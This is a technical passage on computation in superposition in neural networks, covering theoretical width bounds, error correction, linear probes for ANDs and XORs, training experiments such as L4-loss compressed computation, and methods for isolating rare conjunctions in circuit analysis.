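Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active concepts and a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, where m is the number of concepts. If the concepts reach the layer in superposition, the number grows roughly as √m. These results describe very large m. Shi and colleagues note that the first bound contains the eighth power of log₂ m, which is about 25 billion for a million concepts, so the bound doesn't give a practical width.

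### Why errors need correcting between layers

The readings in this scheme are only approximately 0 or 1, and a circuit with several steps must feed them into further ANDs. If A and B are each off by up to ε, then ReLU(A + B − 1) can be off by 2ε. An initial error of 0.01 could therefore grow to 0.64 after six steps, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

A nonlinear step can stop this growth. For example, the function

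ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

is 0 for every x below 0.25 and 1 for every x above 0.75, so it removes any error smaller than a quarter. Applying it to each concept separately would take two neurons per concept and defeat the purpose of sharing. Hänni and colleagues instead construct a correction layer that works on the compressed activation and shrinks the interference for all the concepts together.

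A network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 concepts at each step by alternating AND layers with correction layers. This works for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. For d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 260,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and a reduction that grows with the number of active concepts.

Whether a later layer can build on a concept also depends on how clearly the activations separate examples with the concept from those without it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear probe can perfectly separate each of two concepts while their AND remains inseparable even after another layer of neurons. This can happen when the gap between positives and negatives is extremely narrow. If every probe output is close to 0 or 1, two neurons are enough to make the AND linearly separable. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to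 check how far the scores lie from the threshold.

### When an approximate reading is enough

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) distinguish between using a linear readout to recover every concept's value and using it only to decide whether each concept is present. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the readout can't recover every value exactly, but it can still decide exactly which concepts are present.

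The last section's three directions, 120 degrees apart, give readings of 1, −½ and −½ when only the first concept is active, and ½, ½ and −1 when the first two are. Most of these readings are wrong, but a threshold of ¼ correctly identifies which concepts are active whenever at most two are.

An approximate linear reading is enough when its error is smaller than the margin of the decision that uses it. A circuit that must pass clean values to many further steps needs thresholding or another nonlinear correction.

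Real dictionaries of features allow fewer concepts to be active before linear detection fails than random directions do. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. For each, they calculated how many concepts can be active before no linear threshold rule can reliably detect at least one of them. All 40 reached this limit with 4 to 40 fewer active concepts than random directions of the same number and width. The limit applies to the worst combination of active concepts and does not measure how often detection fails on ordinary text.

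Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated the width at which threshold units can read every pairwise AND from one activation with random concept directions. Each unit adds up the readings of its two concepts, which gives about 0, 1 or 2, and compares the sum with a threshold. Their leading-order formulas give the following approximate widths for a million concepts with 20 active:

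| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per input close to zero | 5,400 | 3,400 |
| No errors on almost every input | 4,700 | 3,200 |

On each input, 190 pairs have both concepts active, while about 20 million have exactly one. This makes false alarms a greater risk than misses, so the best threshold is above 1.5.

The two requirements differ because errors come in clusters. If an absent concept gets a high reading, it can push its pairs with all 20 active concepts over the threshold at once. A few bad inputs can then account for most of the errors, and a small test set may contain none of them.

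### Storing concepts and computing them

The number of sparse concepts a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a layer can compute far fewer concepts than it can store.

Their argument counts the information in the weights. Suppose one network design can compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. The weights must then encode which list it is, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A fixed number of n × n weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds on the order of n² bits. The width n must therefore be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′), so a network of width n can compute at most on the order of n² / log n ANDs. For n = 4,096, that is about 1.4 million if the unknown constant is one and the logarithm is to base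 2.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. It needs on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, though the paper's abstract gives a slightly smaller logarithmic factor. Its outputs are exact, so later steps can use them without accumulating errors. The basic version assumes at most two active inputs, and the required size grows exponentially as more become active.

Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound doesn't apply to the all-pairs construction of Hänni and colleagues, which computes about m²/2 ANDs with only about √m neurons. The bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list in a large family, whereas the set of all pairs is always the same, so the weights don't have to encode which list was chosen. A network specialised for one task can also need less than the bound.

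### Does training produce such circuits?

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A series of experiments on "compressed computation" shows how hard it is to tell whether training has found them.

As Shi and colleagues recount, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 outputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like evidence of computation in superposition. But the network had a residual connection, which carries the input around the neurons to the output. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that this connection and the input encoding together amounted to adding a linear mixture of the inputs to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

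In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only half of the outputs. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network computing only half of them.

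Raising errors to the fourth power heavily penalizes ignoring an output. A single error of 1 and ten errors of about 0.32 have the same sum of squares, but the sum of fourth powers is 1 for the single error and about 0.1 for the ten smaller ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When they took the activation values that one input produced and placed them on another input's neurons, the largest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. A simplified copy of the network, with the same sets but only three adjustable numbers, had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network.

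This is good evidence that the small network computes in superposition, because the target no longer contains the mixture and the intervention confirms the mechanism. But computing the ReLU of single inputs is simpler than computing conjunctions, and language models are trained to minimise −ln p rather than a squared or fourth-power error.

Some experiments have trained networks directly to compute ANDs. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their methods, routing inputs through shared channels, in small trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a network trained on the all-pairs task, unlike the sparse ones constructed in the theory.

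The evidence for error correction in language models is much weaker. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small hardly affected its output. Error correction would have this effect, but they call the evidence weak.

### Conjunctions that no circuit needs

A linear probe can find a conjunction even if the network never learned to compute it. Take four neurons that read A and B with weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with no bias. Their outputs after ReLU are as follows:

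| Active concepts | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"A and B" exactly equals half the sum of the first two columns minus half the sum of the last two. A layer with random weights contains many neurons of all four kinds. Hänni and colleagues prove that if such an untrained layer is wide enough, every pairwise AND of sparse inputs can be read from it linearly with a small error.

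The same layer makes XOR readable, which is true when exactly one of two concepts is present, because

A XOR B = A + B − 2(A AND B).

Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains a puzzling result from 2024. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of them negated, and probed LLaMA-2-13B at the end of each statement. A linear probe could detect whether a statement was either attributed to Alice or negated, but not both. The model had no obvious use for this XOR, yet probes for it and the other XORs Marks tried were almost perfectly accurate.

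The explanation isn't settled. Marks repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that chance alone did not account for the result. However, the theorem assumes that the random layer receives both concepts clearly, and a fully shuffled network may not pass them on clearly. Another researcher who tried a similar XOR on product reviews got at most 75% accuracy, which a linear probe can reach without any representation of XOR by getting three of the four combinations right.

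XOR directions could also mislead a probe for A if B is too rare to appear in its training data. Without B, "A" and "A XOR B" have the same labels, so the probe may learn a mixture of the two directions. Once B appears, the XOR part favors the wrong label. If both parts were equally strong, they would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance. Marks's plots suggest that XOR directions are weaker than the directions for the original concepts, which may be why probes usually keep working after such changes.

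Accidental conjunctions also limit what the earlier test for a column sum of nine can show, because any nonlinear layer might combine the two digits by chance. Enrichment makes these conjunctions easier to detect, since a probe trained on thousands of constructed positives can find a weak direction that it would miss with only ten. The study of digits in other bases had a similar problem when its probes decoded some intermediate quantities from untrained networks.

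### When more data doesn't help

Constructing more examples helps only if there is an intermediate concept to find. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The model must combine the first and last names, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the athlete. They narrowed the lookup to five layers with about 50,000 neurons but could not explain how those neurons perform it.

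They also trained toy networks of one or two layers to map pairs of integers to fixed random labels, 0 or 1. Although they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked, they found these networks no easier to interpret and saw no sparse structure or meaningful intermediate states.

This result is difficult to trace. It appears in the first of the Google DeepMind team's five posts, which refers readers to the fourth, but that post contains only a general argument about memorisation and no such experiment. A reader who had looked for it there asked the team, and added a note in January 2024 saying they had replied privately that they ran several toy experiments but left them out because the results were all negative. Readers therefore have only a brief description by which to judge the experiments.

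The fourth post gives a reason for the failure. If the labels are random, knowing the label of (12, 7) doesn't help predict the label of (12, 8). No general rule connects the pairs to their labels, so intermediate concepts shared by many pairs wouldn't help a network. Its neurons amount to a lookup table, and describing them in more detail would still only produce a lookup table.

The toy experiment is therefore a poor guide to arithmetic, where the same carry rule applies to every problem. Many tasks combine rules with exceptions. Most English plurals follow a rule, for example, but a model has to memorise "children". A researcher could hope to find a circuit for the rule without being able to break down the exceptions any further.

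### Testing a rare step

Circuit research usually starts with choosing a behaviour and curating a dataset that elicits it (University of Cambridge, 2025). One of the lecture's examples is "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", which a model should complete with a number above 32. For a rare conjunction, the dataset also needs near misses, because inputs that merely contain A would also trigger many other steps.

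Four groups of inputs are enough to isolate the conjunction: both concepts, A only, B only, and neither. Suppose that removing a component raises the loss by 5.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 nats in these groups. The part of the effect specific to the conjunction is

5.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 4.6.

If the component dealt only with A, its effect would be similar in the first two groups and would mostly cancel. Nanda and colleagues made this kind of comparison for single neurons. They checked how much more strongly each neuron responded to "Michael Jordan" than its responses to names such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith" would predict.

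If many neurons share the computation, the researcher has to intervene on all of them together, for instance by shifting the activation along the direction a probe has found. For an input with only A, this shift should make the network behave as if B were also present, while a shift of the same size in a random direction should not. An accidental conjunction would pass the decoding test but usually fail this one, because later layers are unlikely to respond to it.
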